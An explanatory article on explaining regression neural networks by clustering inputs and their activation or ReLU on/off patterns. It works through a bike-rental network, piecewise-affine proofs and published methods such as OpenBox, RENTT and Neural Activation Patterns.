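# Explaining regression neural networks by grouping inputs and matching the groups to activation patterns

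## Regression networks, activations and clusters

A regression neural network takes in a list of measurements and outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as a price, a temperature or a distance. Training adjusts its weights, often many thousands of them, until its outputs are close to known values. Nobody can tell from the weights alone why the output was 300 for one input and 40 for another. To explain such differences, one family of methods sorts inputs into groups and matches each group to a pattern of activity inside the network. If the match is sound, a reader can study a short list of the kinds of input that the network handles alike instead of thousands of separate cases.

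### A network that predicts bike rentals

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) dataset holds a little over 17,000 hourly records from the Capital Bikeshare system in Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. Each record gives the date, the time, the weather and the number of bikes rented in that hour. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) converted each record into 19 input numbers and trained a regression network on them. They encoded the hour, the weekday and the month each as a sine and a cosine, so that 11 p.m. and midnight are close together instead of at opposite ends of a scale.

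The 19 numbers pass through two layers of hidden units between the input and the output, with 256 units in the first layer and 64 in the second. Each hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum z. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's forecast is a weighted sum of the 64 values in the second layer, plus a constant.

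Suppose one unit has positive weights on warmth and late-afternoon hours and a negative weight on rain. At 5 p.m. on a warm, dry day its sum is 2.3, so it passes on 2.3 and counts as active, or on. At 3 a.m. in the rain its sum is −1.1, so it passes on zero and counts as off. An activation vector lists the values of a layer's units for one input, so the second layer's vector has 64 values. An on/off pattern records only whether each unit is active, as a one or a zero, and has 320 entries for the whole network. Researchers use "activation pattern" loosely for either, or for a rule that describes a set of them.

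Comparing activation vectors can give different results from comparing their on/off patterns. The vectors (2.3, 0, 0.4) and (0.1, 0, 5.0) are far apart but have the same on/off pattern, 1, 0, 1. The vectors (0.01, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are nearly identical but have different on/off patterns.

An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one complete on/off pattern. Inside a region, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, but there are usually far too many regions to use each one as a group. Cheng and colleagues point out that a trained network may produce a nearly separate pattern for each input. A region that contains only one hour of rentals explains only that hour, so an explanation method has to merge the regions, or the inputs, into fewer and larger groups.

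### Why a number is harder to explain than a class

Most research on explaining networks concerns classifiers, whose output is a category such as "cat" or "dog". In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) list what an analyst loses by moving from classification to regression. Classes come with background knowledge, a boundary separates one class from the next, and a classifier's output can also serve as a measure of its uncertainty. A forecast of 300 bikes has none of these properties. The lack of classes is a particular problem for grouping. Someone who clusters a classifier's activations can check whether a group consists mostly of dogs and name it accordingly, but hours of bike rental have no such labels, and the forecasts run continuously from very few bikes to many hundreds.

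Cutting the output into bands (quiet, normal, busy) discards much of what the network computes. Letzgus and colleagues observe that many different functions cross a threshold at the same place. For example, a price P and the quantity P²/1000 exceed 1,000 under exactly the same conditions, so explaining the crossing cannot distinguish them, even though the second quantity is 1,440 when P is 1,200.

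The correct explanation of a prediction also depends on what the prediction is compared with, which Letzgus and colleagues call the reference value. "Why is this item valued at 1,200 dollars?" is an incomplete question until someone adds a comparison, such as "rather than its usual 1,000". Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, so the item sells for 1,100. If the price is measured from zero, each bidder deserves roughly half the credit for it. If it is measured from a base price of 1,000 set by the seller, only the first bidder contributed to the extra 100.

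Later work builds the reference value into the method. *XpertAI* (2024) splits a regression model's output into additive parts, each covering one range of output values, so that a user can ask for an explanation within a range. A reference close to the prediction makes some features more prominent than a distant reference does. *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (Letzgus, 2024) applies such explanations to monitoring wind turbines. These attribution methods divide one prediction among the input features, ideally in the prediction's own unit. Grouping methods have a different purpose, so the need for a reference value carries over to them better than these ways of supplying one. A group can still provide its own reference value, the average forecast for its members. If the hours in a group really are similar, a user can reasonably ask why one hour gets a forecast of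 300 when the group's average is 250.

### Four ways of forming groups

Clustering means sorting items so that those in one group are more alike than those in different groups. Here each item is an input, and its activation vector gives its position, so an hour of bike rental becomes a point in a space of 64 dimensions. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, write that intuitive ideas of a cluster are "poorly defined and highly context sensitive". They also distinguish clustering from partitioning, a distinction that many practitioners ignore. Partitioning puts every point in some group, even when the data has no clear clusters. Clustering, in their stricter sense, looks for points that belong together and may leave others out.

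**K-means** divides data into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. The algorithm places k centres, for instance on randomly chosen points. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. According to *Clustering*, a chapter in the user guide for the machine learning library scikit-learn, the process always settles, but sometimes on a solution that is only locally best. Different starting centres can therefore give different groups, so users often run the algorithm several times. K-means works poorly on clusters with long or irregular shapes, and distances become less informative in very high dimensions.

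A **Gaussian mixture** treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, width and orientation. The algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each cloud produced each point and adjusting the clouds to fit those probabilities. An hour can therefore belong 70% to one group and 30% to another. K-means is the special case of small, round clouds of equal size. A Gaussian mixture needs more data than k-means because it also has to estimate each cloud's shape. In 64 dimensions, describing the full shape of one cloud takes 2,080 numbers, and estimation becomes difficult when a cloud has too few points, according to scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models*. The algorithm also uses every cloud it is given, so the analyst needs held-out data or a statistical criterion to choose the number of clouds.

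**Hierarchical clustering**, in its usual bottom-up form, starts with every point as its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until one remains. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get the clusters. There are several ways to define which groups are closest. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest pair of points from the two groups, complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward's method makes the merge that adds least to the squared spread within groups. It tends to give groups of fairly regular size, while single linkage gives the most uneven ones.

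**HDBSCAN** looks for dense areas separated by sparse ones. For each point it finds the core distance, which is the distance to the point's kth nearest neighbour, where k is here a small number such as five. It then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of the actual distance and their two core distances, which moves isolated points away from everything else. The algorithm links all the points into a tree and removes the longest links first. When a cluster splits into two pieces that both reach a minimum size, each piece becomes a cluster. Smaller pieces are treated as noise. The standard version keeps the clusters that survive over the widest range of densities and leaves the remaining points ungrouped. This is useful in exploratory work, because a large number of ungrouped points is a sign that the data may have little cluster structure.

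| Algorithm | What the analyst sets | Does every input get a group? | Can it place a new input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Number of groups | Yes | Yes, by nearest centre |
| Gaussian mixture | Number of clouds | Yes, with probabilities | Yes, by most probable cloud |
| Hierarchical | Linkage, and number of groups or cutting height | Yes | Not designed to |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum group size, number of neighbours | No | Not designed to |

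### From recorded activations to described groups

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) describe a typical version of the procedure in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* and test it on image classifiers. They choose a layer, run a set of inputs through the network and record the activation vector for each. They divide each unit's values by its largest absolute value, which stops units with a wide range from dominating the distances and keeps zero at zero. They then cluster the vectors by Euclidean distance, using HDBSCAN because the number of groups isn't known in advance, and look at the inputs in each group. The clustering doesn't use class labels, so the same steps apply to a regression network, though the groups are harder to name.

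The rescaling step deserves more attention than it usually gets. Letzgus and colleagues write the two-bidder auction as a small ReLU network with three hidden units, which compute the sum of the bids, the first bid minus the second, and the second minus the first. Half the total of the three activations is the higher bid. Take three auctions:

- Auction A has bids of 1,100 and 900, and its activation vector is (2000, 200, 0).
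- Auction B has bids of 900 and 1,100, which give (2000, 0, 200).
- Auction C has bids of 2,100 and 1,900, which give (4000, 200, 0).

On the raw values, A is about 283 from B and 2,000 from C, so a clustering algorithm would group A with B, the auction at the same price level. Rescaling the values as Bäuerle and colleagues do changes the distances to about 1.41 and 0.5, which groups A with C, where the same bidder wins. Clustering by on/off patterns also groups A with C. Neither grouping is wrong, but the analyst chose between them by choosing a scale, quite possibly without noticing. Cheng and colleagues make a similar choice openly. They cluster on/off patterns from a simpler network that imitates the original, and for the bike data they count a mismatch ten times as heavily if the unit is on for the input in question.

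Once the groups are found, the analyst describes them in terms of the inputs. The description may be a rule, such as "working day, 7 to 9 a.m., no rain", together with its support, the number of examined inputs that satisfy it. Cheng and colleagues instead fit a simple weighted-score model that predicts the group from the inputs, and interpret its weights. The last step is to test the description on held-out data, which are inputs not used to find the groups or the rule. In this example, the test checks whether new hours that satisfy the rule fall in the group, and whether new hours in the group satisfy the rule. Without this test, the description may apply only to the examples used to find it.

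Some analysts work in the opposite direction, from inputs to activations. They might separate rush hours from weekend afternoons and compare the average activations of the two sets. These groups are easy to describe because the analyst chose them. However, almost any two sets of hours will differ somewhere among 320 units, so a difference does not prove that the network relies on the distinction. Starting from the activations lets the network's internal state determine the groups, but a group may then have no short description. Bäuerle and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept missing from the supplied inputs cannot form a group, even if the network has learned it.

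### Fidelity, accuracy and three separate questions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe clustering as a "primitive" form of explanation. It finds the group an input belongs to and uses the network's output on a typical member as a proxy for its behaviour. They credit it with being testable and with letting the analyst trade simplicity against detail by changing the number of groups. Their main criticism is that it is not causal, since it does not trace the steps from input to output. Replacing individual activations with their group's centre also loses some information. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020), which builds such a proxy for classifiers, treats the size of that loss as something to measure.

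A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the network, and in this field it usually consists of one linear formula per group. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs, while its accuracy is how closely its outputs match the true values. Suppose the network predicts 300 rentals for an hour that actually had 250. A surrogate that predicts 295 has high fidelity and poor accuracy. One that predicts 255 is more accurate but explains the network less well, because it hides the network's mistake. Cheng and colleagues combine the two aims when they train their imitating network, with a weight of 0.7 on squared distance from the original network's output and 0.3 on squared distance from the true value. In this example, the best compromise would be 285. Mixing the aims is reasonable if the goal is a good, readable forecaster, but less so if the goal is to find out what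 the original network does.

Even when fidelity is high, it remains to be checked whether the groups reflect some organisation in the network and whether other people can test them. K-means returns k groups even from a shapeless cloud of points, so finding groups is not evidence of such organisation. For other people to test the groups, the description must be precise enough to fail a test, and the groups must be stable, staying much the same when the data, the settings or the random seed change slightly. Stability does not show that the groups are real, since an algorithm can divide a shapeless cloud in the same arbitrary place every time.

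The grouping may not hold for other inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between how well an explanation fits the data it was built from and how well it works on later data, and they suspect that clustering may do poorly at the latter if outliers can upset it. A rule about rush hours may hold throughout 2011 and 2012 and still fail on the first morning of a transit strike. If neither the training data nor the analysed data contained such a morning, it is an out-of-distribution input, and k-means will still assign it to the nearest group.

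## What can be proved about inputs that share an on/off pattern

A ReLU network defines its own grouping of inputs, without a clustering algorithm or a choice of k. Two inputs belong to the same group if they share a complete on/off pattern. A short proof shows why the network computes a single affine formula for every input in a group, meaning a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.

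### From layers to a single formula

Take a network with two hidden layers, like the one that forecasts bike rentals. Let x be the list of input numbers. The matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ hold the weights of the two hidden layers and the output, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the constants that each layer adds. The first hidden layer computes the sums W₁x + b₁ and applies ReLU to each of them. For any one input, this has the same effect as multiplying each sum by one if the unit is on and by zero if it is off, so a matrix can do the work of ReLU. Let S₁ be the matrix with the first layer's on/off pattern along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and let S₂ be the same for the second layer. The activations H₁ and H₂ and the output f(x) are then:

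H₁ = S₁(W₁x + b₁)

H₂ = S₂(W₂H₁ + b₂)

f(x) = W₃H₂ + b₃

Substituting each line into the next and multiplying out gives:

f(x) = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁x + (W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃)

The weights stay fixed after training, and S₁ and S₂ are the same for every input with the same pattern. The product in front of x is therefore a fixed matrix A and the bracket is a fixed constant c, so f(x) = Ax + c throughout the activation region. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) gives this derivation and extends it to any depth by induction. If the layers so far are affine for a fixed pattern, the next layer applies another affine map and another fixed diagonal matrix, so the result is still affine.

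For a regression network with one output, A is a single row of slopes, one per input number. In a classifier, the same formula gives only the scores, which a final step turns into probabilities. The proof therefore suits regression somewhat better than classification, although most researchers who built methods on it tested them on classifiers.

The proof also shows that each region is a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided region that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A first-layer unit is on wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some value, so its boundary is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. The boundary of a second-layer unit can bend, but only where it crosses a first-layer boundary, because the second layer's sums are affine in x as long as the first layer's pattern stays the same. A complete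 pattern therefore amounts to a finite list of linear inequalities, one for each hidden unit, and its region is the set of inputs that satisfy them all. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the regions are convex polyhedra for every network whose units are piecewise linear.

The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, so every input on the line segment between two of them has the same pattern, and the output changes at a constant rate along that segment. Because the region's boundaries and the output within it are linear, a solver can also find the highest output in a bounded region and prove that it is the highest.

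### A network with two hidden units

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out in full:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

Write s₁ and s₂ for the on/off states of the two units, as ones and zeros. Multiplying out gives a slope of 2s₁ − s₂ for x₁, a slope of 2s₁ + s₂ for x₂, and a constant of 1 − 2s₁. Each of the four patterns then has its own formula:

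| h₁ | h₂ | Where the pattern holds | Formula for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ + 1 |
| Off | Off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1 |

The two boundary lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four wedges, each of which extends to infinity.

At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 4. At (20, 10), h₁ is 29 and h₂ is 10, so the output is 49. Both units are on in both cases, and the formula x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 gives both outputs. At (11, 5.5), halfway between the two inputs, the output is 26.5, which is halfway between 4 and 49. Describing this group by its typical output would be misleading, because its members have the same slopes but very different outputs.

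Equal outputs don't imply a shared pattern either. The input (1, 1.5) also gives 4, but the second unit is off there and the formula is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. Raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output at (2, 1) but only 0.2 at (1, 1.5).

Nearby inputs don't necessarily share a pattern either. The inputs (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) are about 0.14 apart and have outputs of 3.1 and 3.2, but they lie on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂. The slopes are (1, 3) at the first and (2, 2) at the second, so a small change in x₁ has twice as much effect on the output at the second input. The output itself doesn't jump at the line, because both formulas reduce to 4x₁ − 1 there.

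On/off patterns also avoid a scaling problem that affects activation vectors. Suppose we multiply the weights and the constant inside h₁ by 10 and reduce its output weight from 2 to 0.2. Each input's output and on/off pattern stay the same. However, the activation vector for the input (2, 1) changes from (2, 1) to (20, 1), which could change the result of clustering by distance.

Inputs with the same pattern always have the same formula, but inputs with different patterns can share a formula too. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) note in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that a region where the function is linear can contain several activation regions. For example, if every unit in a network's second layer is off, the output is the constant b₃, whatever the first layer's pattern. Grouping by complete patterns would then separate inputs that have the same formula.

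### Reading the formulas off a trained network

An analyst can explain one forecast exactly by running the input through the network, noting which units are on and multiplying the matrices. Chu and colleagues based their OpenBox method on this calculation. It goes through the training inputs and, whenever a new pattern appears, stores that pattern's formula and the inequalities that bound its region. By their count, finding an hour's pattern in the bike network would take about 21,000 multiplications, and computing the formula and boundaries would take about 330,000. Even if all 17,000 hours had different patterns, the total would be about six billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

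The experiments compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of an input, on classifiers that distinguish two kinds of clothing in small images. On 600 test images from each of two datasets, OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions exactly and LIME did not. About half the images had the same explanation as their nearest neighbour, because the two lay in the same region. For the other half, the explanations could differ, as they do for (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1).

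Barua and colleagues compute the same formulas with a method called Re3, which they tested on classifiers for five tabular and two image datasets. They ran it 50 times with different random seeds and got identical rankings of the input features each time. The rankings from LIME had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.73, depending on the dataset. Re3 has no random step, so it always gives the same rankings for the same trained network. Retraining the network from a different seed would be a harder test, because the weights, and therefore the formulas, would change.

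Re3 also estimates how far an input can move before its formula stops applying. In the two-unit example, the input (2, 1) is 0.71 from the line x₁ = x₂ and 1.41 from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so its slopes are valid for any change smaller than 0.71. Barua and colleagues compute such distances by dividing each unit's sum by the length of its weight vector. This is correct for the first layer, but a deeper unit's weights apply to the previous layer's activations, so the result is not a distance between inputs. The correct divisor is the length of the vector of the sum's slopes with respect to the original inputs. The median distances they report for networks trained to classify iris flowers, 0.145 with two layers and 0.109 with three, are therefore unreliable as safe ranges for changing the inputs.

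#### Patterns as clusters

Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, treat each pattern as a cluster and each of its slopes as the importance of a feature within that cluster. They first tried this on an artificial problem with ten true-or-false features, of which only three matter. The target is true if v₁ and v₃ are both true, or if v₂ is true and v₃ is false. They trained a classifier with hidden layers of four and two units on 100,000 simulated cases, with a penalty on large activations. The classifier reached 100% accuracy.

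The trained network had three clusters. In one, every hidden unit was off and the network always predicted false. The other two matched the two halves of the rule. One contained the cases where v₁ and v₃ are true, with a positive slope for v₁ and zero slope for v₂. The other contained the cases where v₂ is true and v₃ is false, with a positive slope for v₂ and zero slope for v₁.

When Picchiotti and Gori removed the penalty and trained again, the network still solved the problem but had eight clusters, one for each combination of the three relevant features. They interpret this as a less abstract solution. The number of clusters therefore depends on how the network is trained, even when the answers are the same. An analyst who correctly found eight clusters in this network could easily be wrong to infer that the problem has eight cases.

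The second test used passenger records from the *Titanic*. The network predicted survival with 77% accuracy and again had three clusters. One contained only third-class men, 4% of the passengers, and the network predicted that all of them died. Another contained first-class women, 16% of the passengers, and the network predicted that all of them survived. The remaining 80% or so were in a mixed cluster that has no short description and had a survival rate of 38%.

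#### Patterns as paths through a tree

The on/off decisions can also form a decision tree. In the two-unit example, the tree first tests whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, then whether x₁ exceeds x₂, and each of the four final branches holds one of the formulas in the table. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) converts whole networks this way with an algorithm called RENTT. A full tree doubles in width with every hidden unit, so RENTT builds only the branches that the available data reach.

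They tested regression networks as well as classifiers, including networks trained on the California Housing dataset and a diabetes dataset. The trees matched the networks' outputs to within rounding error. When they converted classifiers of increasing size, running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about 19 for an earlier exact algorithm. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units gives a running time of 3 to 30 minutes and memory use of 31 to 630 gigabytes.

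The trees leave out unused branches, so if a new input produces a pattern that the data did not contain, the user needs the original network to build a branch for it. The trees are also hard to read, because every question involves a weighted sum of many features. Monke and colleagues describe them as too complex to understand directly and summarise them with scores for each feature.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) start from the same local formulas in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. They provide plots for inspecting the formulas and diagnosing the network, and a way to simplify it by merging formulas. Merging shortens the list of formulas, but the result is no longer guaranteed to match the network exactly.

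### How many regions there are

A network with N hidden units has 2ᴺ conceivable on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶ for the 320 units of the bike network. Many of them can never occur. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with the units ReLU(x + y + 1) and ReLU(x + y). The second can't be on while the first is off, so only three of the four patterns exist. Geometry also limits how many patterns a single layer can have. Eight units with two inputs correspond to eight lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 37 regions, so at most 37 of the 256 conceivable patterns can occur.

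Adding layers quickly raises the limit on the number of regions. Suppose a layer of two units computes 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) for a single input x between 0 and 1. The result rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. Feeding the result into an identical layer makes the graph rise and fall twice. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, produce a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces from one input. According to the bounds that Sattelberg and colleagues review, the maximum number of regions grows polynomially with layer width and exponentially with the number of layers.

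The zigzag requires carefully chosen weights, and ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick established this in two 2019 papers, which Sattelberg and colleagues summarise. In an untrained network, the number of regions along a straight line through the input space tends to grow only in proportion to the number of units. In trained networks, the total number of regions tends to grow as a power of the number of units, with the number of input variables as the exponent. Alexandr and Montúfar report that, for natural random distributions of the weights, the expected number of regions can be much smaller than the maximum.

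This result is useful for theory but of limited help to an analyst. For the bike network, which has 320 units and 19 inputs, such a power would be 320¹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁴⁷, ignoring constant factors. Nearly all of those regions would contain none of the hours in the dataset, so the number of regions the data occupy is more useful for explanation.

Barua and colleagues counted the different on/off patterns in networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The table gives the counts for the training inputs, which made up 80% of each dataset.

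| Dataset | Training inputs (approx.) | 8 units | 8 + 4 units | 16 + 8 + 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 120 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 170 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion sensors | 25,600 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 203,000 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam emails | 3,700 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

Grouping by pattern suits the diabetes survey when the network has eight units, since one region contains two thirds of the test inputs. On the spam data, a three-layer network has fewer than two training emails per region on average. The test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails. Barua and colleagues discuss the increase in regions mainly in terms of depth, but their three-layer networks also have 28 units instead of 12, so these counts can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

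Images share regions less often. When Barua and colleagues fed the raw pixels of handwritten digits to a fully connected network, they found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one for each image. Sattelberg and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the training images shared a region with another, even in simple networks. When a convolutional network first extracted features from the digits, the number of regions fell by 50% to 67%, but thousands remained.

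Small networks can produce far fewer on/off patterns than are possible in principle. Chu and colleagues trained a classifier with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in a plane and found 266 patterns out of about 4.2 million. With ten hidden units and 8,000 clothing images, they found 78 patterns for one pair of classes and 23 for another, out of 1,024. They attribute the low numbers to later layers depending on earlier ones. When they trained the networks to use few weights, all non-negative, the 78 patterns fell to 3 with no loss of test accuracy, and the 23 fell to 18 with almost no loss. Monke and colleagues found networks in which all the data shared one formula, which suggests that the networks were larger than their tasks required.

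These results show that a network's designer can influence the number of occupied regions, at least in small networks. However, the usual penalties on weights and activations are not a reliable way to reduce it. A penalty on activations reduced Picchiotti and Gori's eight clusters to three, but Barua and colleagues found that these penalties sometimes increased the number of regions in deeper networks. For a network that is already trained, the remaining option is to merge regions into a few groups and measure the error this introduces.

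### Where an exact formula falls short

The proof requires units that are linear in pieces, such as ReLU and its variants. One variant, leaky ReLU, multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. Smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid have no point at which a unit switches on, so networks built from them have no exact on/off patterns. An analyst can approximate a smooth curve with straight pieces, but Monke and colleagues point out that adding pieces makes the tree grow exponentially. Groups based on on/off patterns are therefore approximate in a regression network with smooth hidden units.

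An exact formula can still be hard to understand. Chu and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished coats from pullovers with 86.8% test accuracy, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear method. Its local formulas had a weight for each of 784 pixels, and they describe the resulting features as cluttered and possibly hard to understand. When they trained a different network with constraints on its weights, the features resembled recognisable parts, such as the collar of a coat, and accuracy was 86.7%.

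The constant in the formula causes a subtler problem. At (2, 1) in the two-unit example, the slopes are 1 and 3, so x₁ contributes 2, x₂ contributes 3, and the constant of −1 brings the total to 4. The arithmetic is correct, but the contributions start from −1, which is what the formula would give at (0, 0). That point is in a different region, and the network's actual output for it is 1.

This matters for the claim by Monke and colleagues that RENTT provides "ground truth" explanations for judging other methods. On their regression tasks, RENTT's scores differed from those of three common methods by 153% to 549% of the typical score. Some of that difference comes from the choice of reference value. SHAP, one of the three, starts from the average prediction and divides the prediction's difference from it among the features, while RENTT starts from the region's own constant. For a network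 that computes the absolute value of a number, SHAP's scores agreed with RENTT's after an adjustment for this offset. The network alone determines the slopes, but the credit each feature gets also depends on the reference value, as in the auction with two bidders.

To score a feature for the whole dataset, RENTT averages over regions with equal weight, so a region with one input counts as much as a region with a thousand. On the California Housing data, its feature ranking agreed only weakly with the rankings from two other global methods. Weighting each region by its number of inputs would be just as exact and could produce a different ranking.

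Finally, a slope describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same, which may be impossible. Picchiotti and Gori warn that slopes are hard to interpret as importance when inputs are strongly correlated. Their *Titanic* data includes both gender and title, so the network can divide the effect of being a woman between the two in many ways without changing its predictions. The problem is stricter in the bike data. No real change of hour alters the sine slightly and leaves the cosine the same, so the slope for the sine alone describes hours that don't exist. To find the effect of moving from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m., an analyst has to combine both slopes and check that the two hours are in the same region.

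## What clustering the activations of trained networks has found

On/off patterns give exact groups, but usually far too many. To get fewer, many researchers cluster the activations first and then look for what the clusters mean. These exploratory studies have no correct grouping to compare their results with, so success usually means that a person can name what the members of a group have in common.

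The practice dates from the 1980s, when Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained small networks to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock, and used hierarchical clustering to find echoes with similar effects on the hidden units. Watanabe (2018) instead clustered the hidden units, describing each by its correlations with the network's input and output values. This method works with continuous outputs and shows which parts of a network have similar functions. However, it doesn't group the inputs, so it can't show which hours in bike rental data a network processes similarly.

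### Groups that people can name

The Neural Activation Patterns method of Bäuerle and colleagues clusters a layer's rescaled activations with HDBSCAN, but image networks need an extra step. Each unit of a convolutional layer scans the whole image and produces a grid of values, one per location, so a dog in the top left corner would have very different activations from the same dog in the bottom right. The method removes the location by replacing each grid with a summary, such as its mean or maximum. Using the maximum grouped pictures that have an artificial white background with pictures that only contain bright areas, while using the mean and standard deviation together kept them apart.

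Many of the resulting groups are easy to recognise. In the first layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, there were separate groups for left-leaning, right-leaning and upright ones. In a late layer of a network that classifies photographs, one group consisted of people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues then found that almost all the training photographs of tench, a kind of fish, showed a person holding one, so the network may have learned to recognise the angler instead of the fish.

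Evidence that people agree on the names is weaker. Eight machine learning practitioners gave short titles to a selection of groups, and their titles were mostly similar. The study was informal and did not compare these groups with groups formed in another way, such as from each picture's nearest neighbours. Bäuerle and colleagues also found that more input data generally produced more and finer groups, and that different subsets of the data could produce different groups.

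Clustering on/off patterns can also produce recognisable groups. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model. They recorded which units in a layer were above their threshold for each word or word fragment in a sample of text. They measured the distance between two patterns as the number of units whose states differed (the Hamming distance) and grouped the patterns with HDBSCAN. Clusters in early layers grouped items such as "http" and "https". One in a later layer contained different expressions for groups of patients in medical trials.

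Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that this worked without the sizes of the activations. In their view, a long on/off pattern still confines the activations to a small region because it imposes so many inequalities. GPT-2 uses a smooth variant of ReLU, so its patterns don't correspond to exact linear formulas. It also predicts which of many possible words comes next, which makes it closer to a classifier than to a regression network.

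A group of inputs can be recognisable without having a natural boundary. Black and colleagues argue that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so any small enough region of activation space should contain inputs with similar meanings. They add that the choice of clustering algorithm is unimportant as long as it groups nearby points. If that is right, an analyst could divide a continuum with no natural boundaries into small pieces and still find a sensible name for each.

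Their better evidence for boundaries comes from an image classifier. For each pair of images, they counted the units that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided that count by the distance between the two activation vectors. This ratio was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network, so training had concentrated the boundaries between classes at least a little. A regression network has no classes to separate.

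### A radio receiver with a band instead of groups

The most informative negative result comes from *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), by Tuononen, Vu and colleagues at Nokia and the University of Eastern Finland. They applied the method to DeepRx, a convolutional network that recovers the transmitted bits from a radio signal. Each input is half a millisecond of signal, received by two antennas and divided into 14 time steps and 192 frequencies. These results are from the paper's first version (May 2025), which the team later retitled.

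DeepRx is trained to classify each bit as a one or a zero, so it is not strictly a regression network. But its outputs are continuous numbers, which are positive if the bit is probably a one, negative if it is probably a zero, and close to zero if the evidence is weak. Each input also contains thousands of bits, so it has no single class to name its group after. In this respect, DeepRx is more like a network that forecasts bike rentals than one that classifies dogs.

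Tuononen and colleagues compared the original method, which they call the baseline, with a version of their own. Their version has four steps:

1. Rescale each channel, which is the convolutional counterpart of a hidden unit, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over all signals.
2. For each signal, estimate how the channel's 2,688 values are distributed, using a smooth curve instead of their mean. Record the curve's height at ten points, which gives 640 numbers for a layer with 64 channels.
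3. Compare signals by the Jensen-Shannon distance between their curves.
4. Cluster the signals with HDBSCAN.

The second step keeps information that a mean discards. A channel that responds strongly in a few places can have the same mean as one that responds weakly everywhere, but the two curves will differ. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far two distributions p and q are from their average:

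D(p, q) = √( ½ Σ [ p log(2p/(p + q)) + q log(2q/(p + q)) ] )

The sum runs over the recorded points. If p and q are the same, both logarithms are zero, so the distance is zero. The formula is symmetric in p and q, so swapping the two signals doesn't change the distance.

With the HDBSCAN settings that Bäuerle and colleagues recommend, the baseline left 59% to 97% of the signals ungrouped, and the share rose as the team added data. The new version didn't solve this problem. The baseline also left 73% to 95% of photographs ungrouped when the team applied it to an image classifier. Bäuerle and colleagues didn't report this share for their own experiments, so their recognisable groups may describe only a minority of the images.

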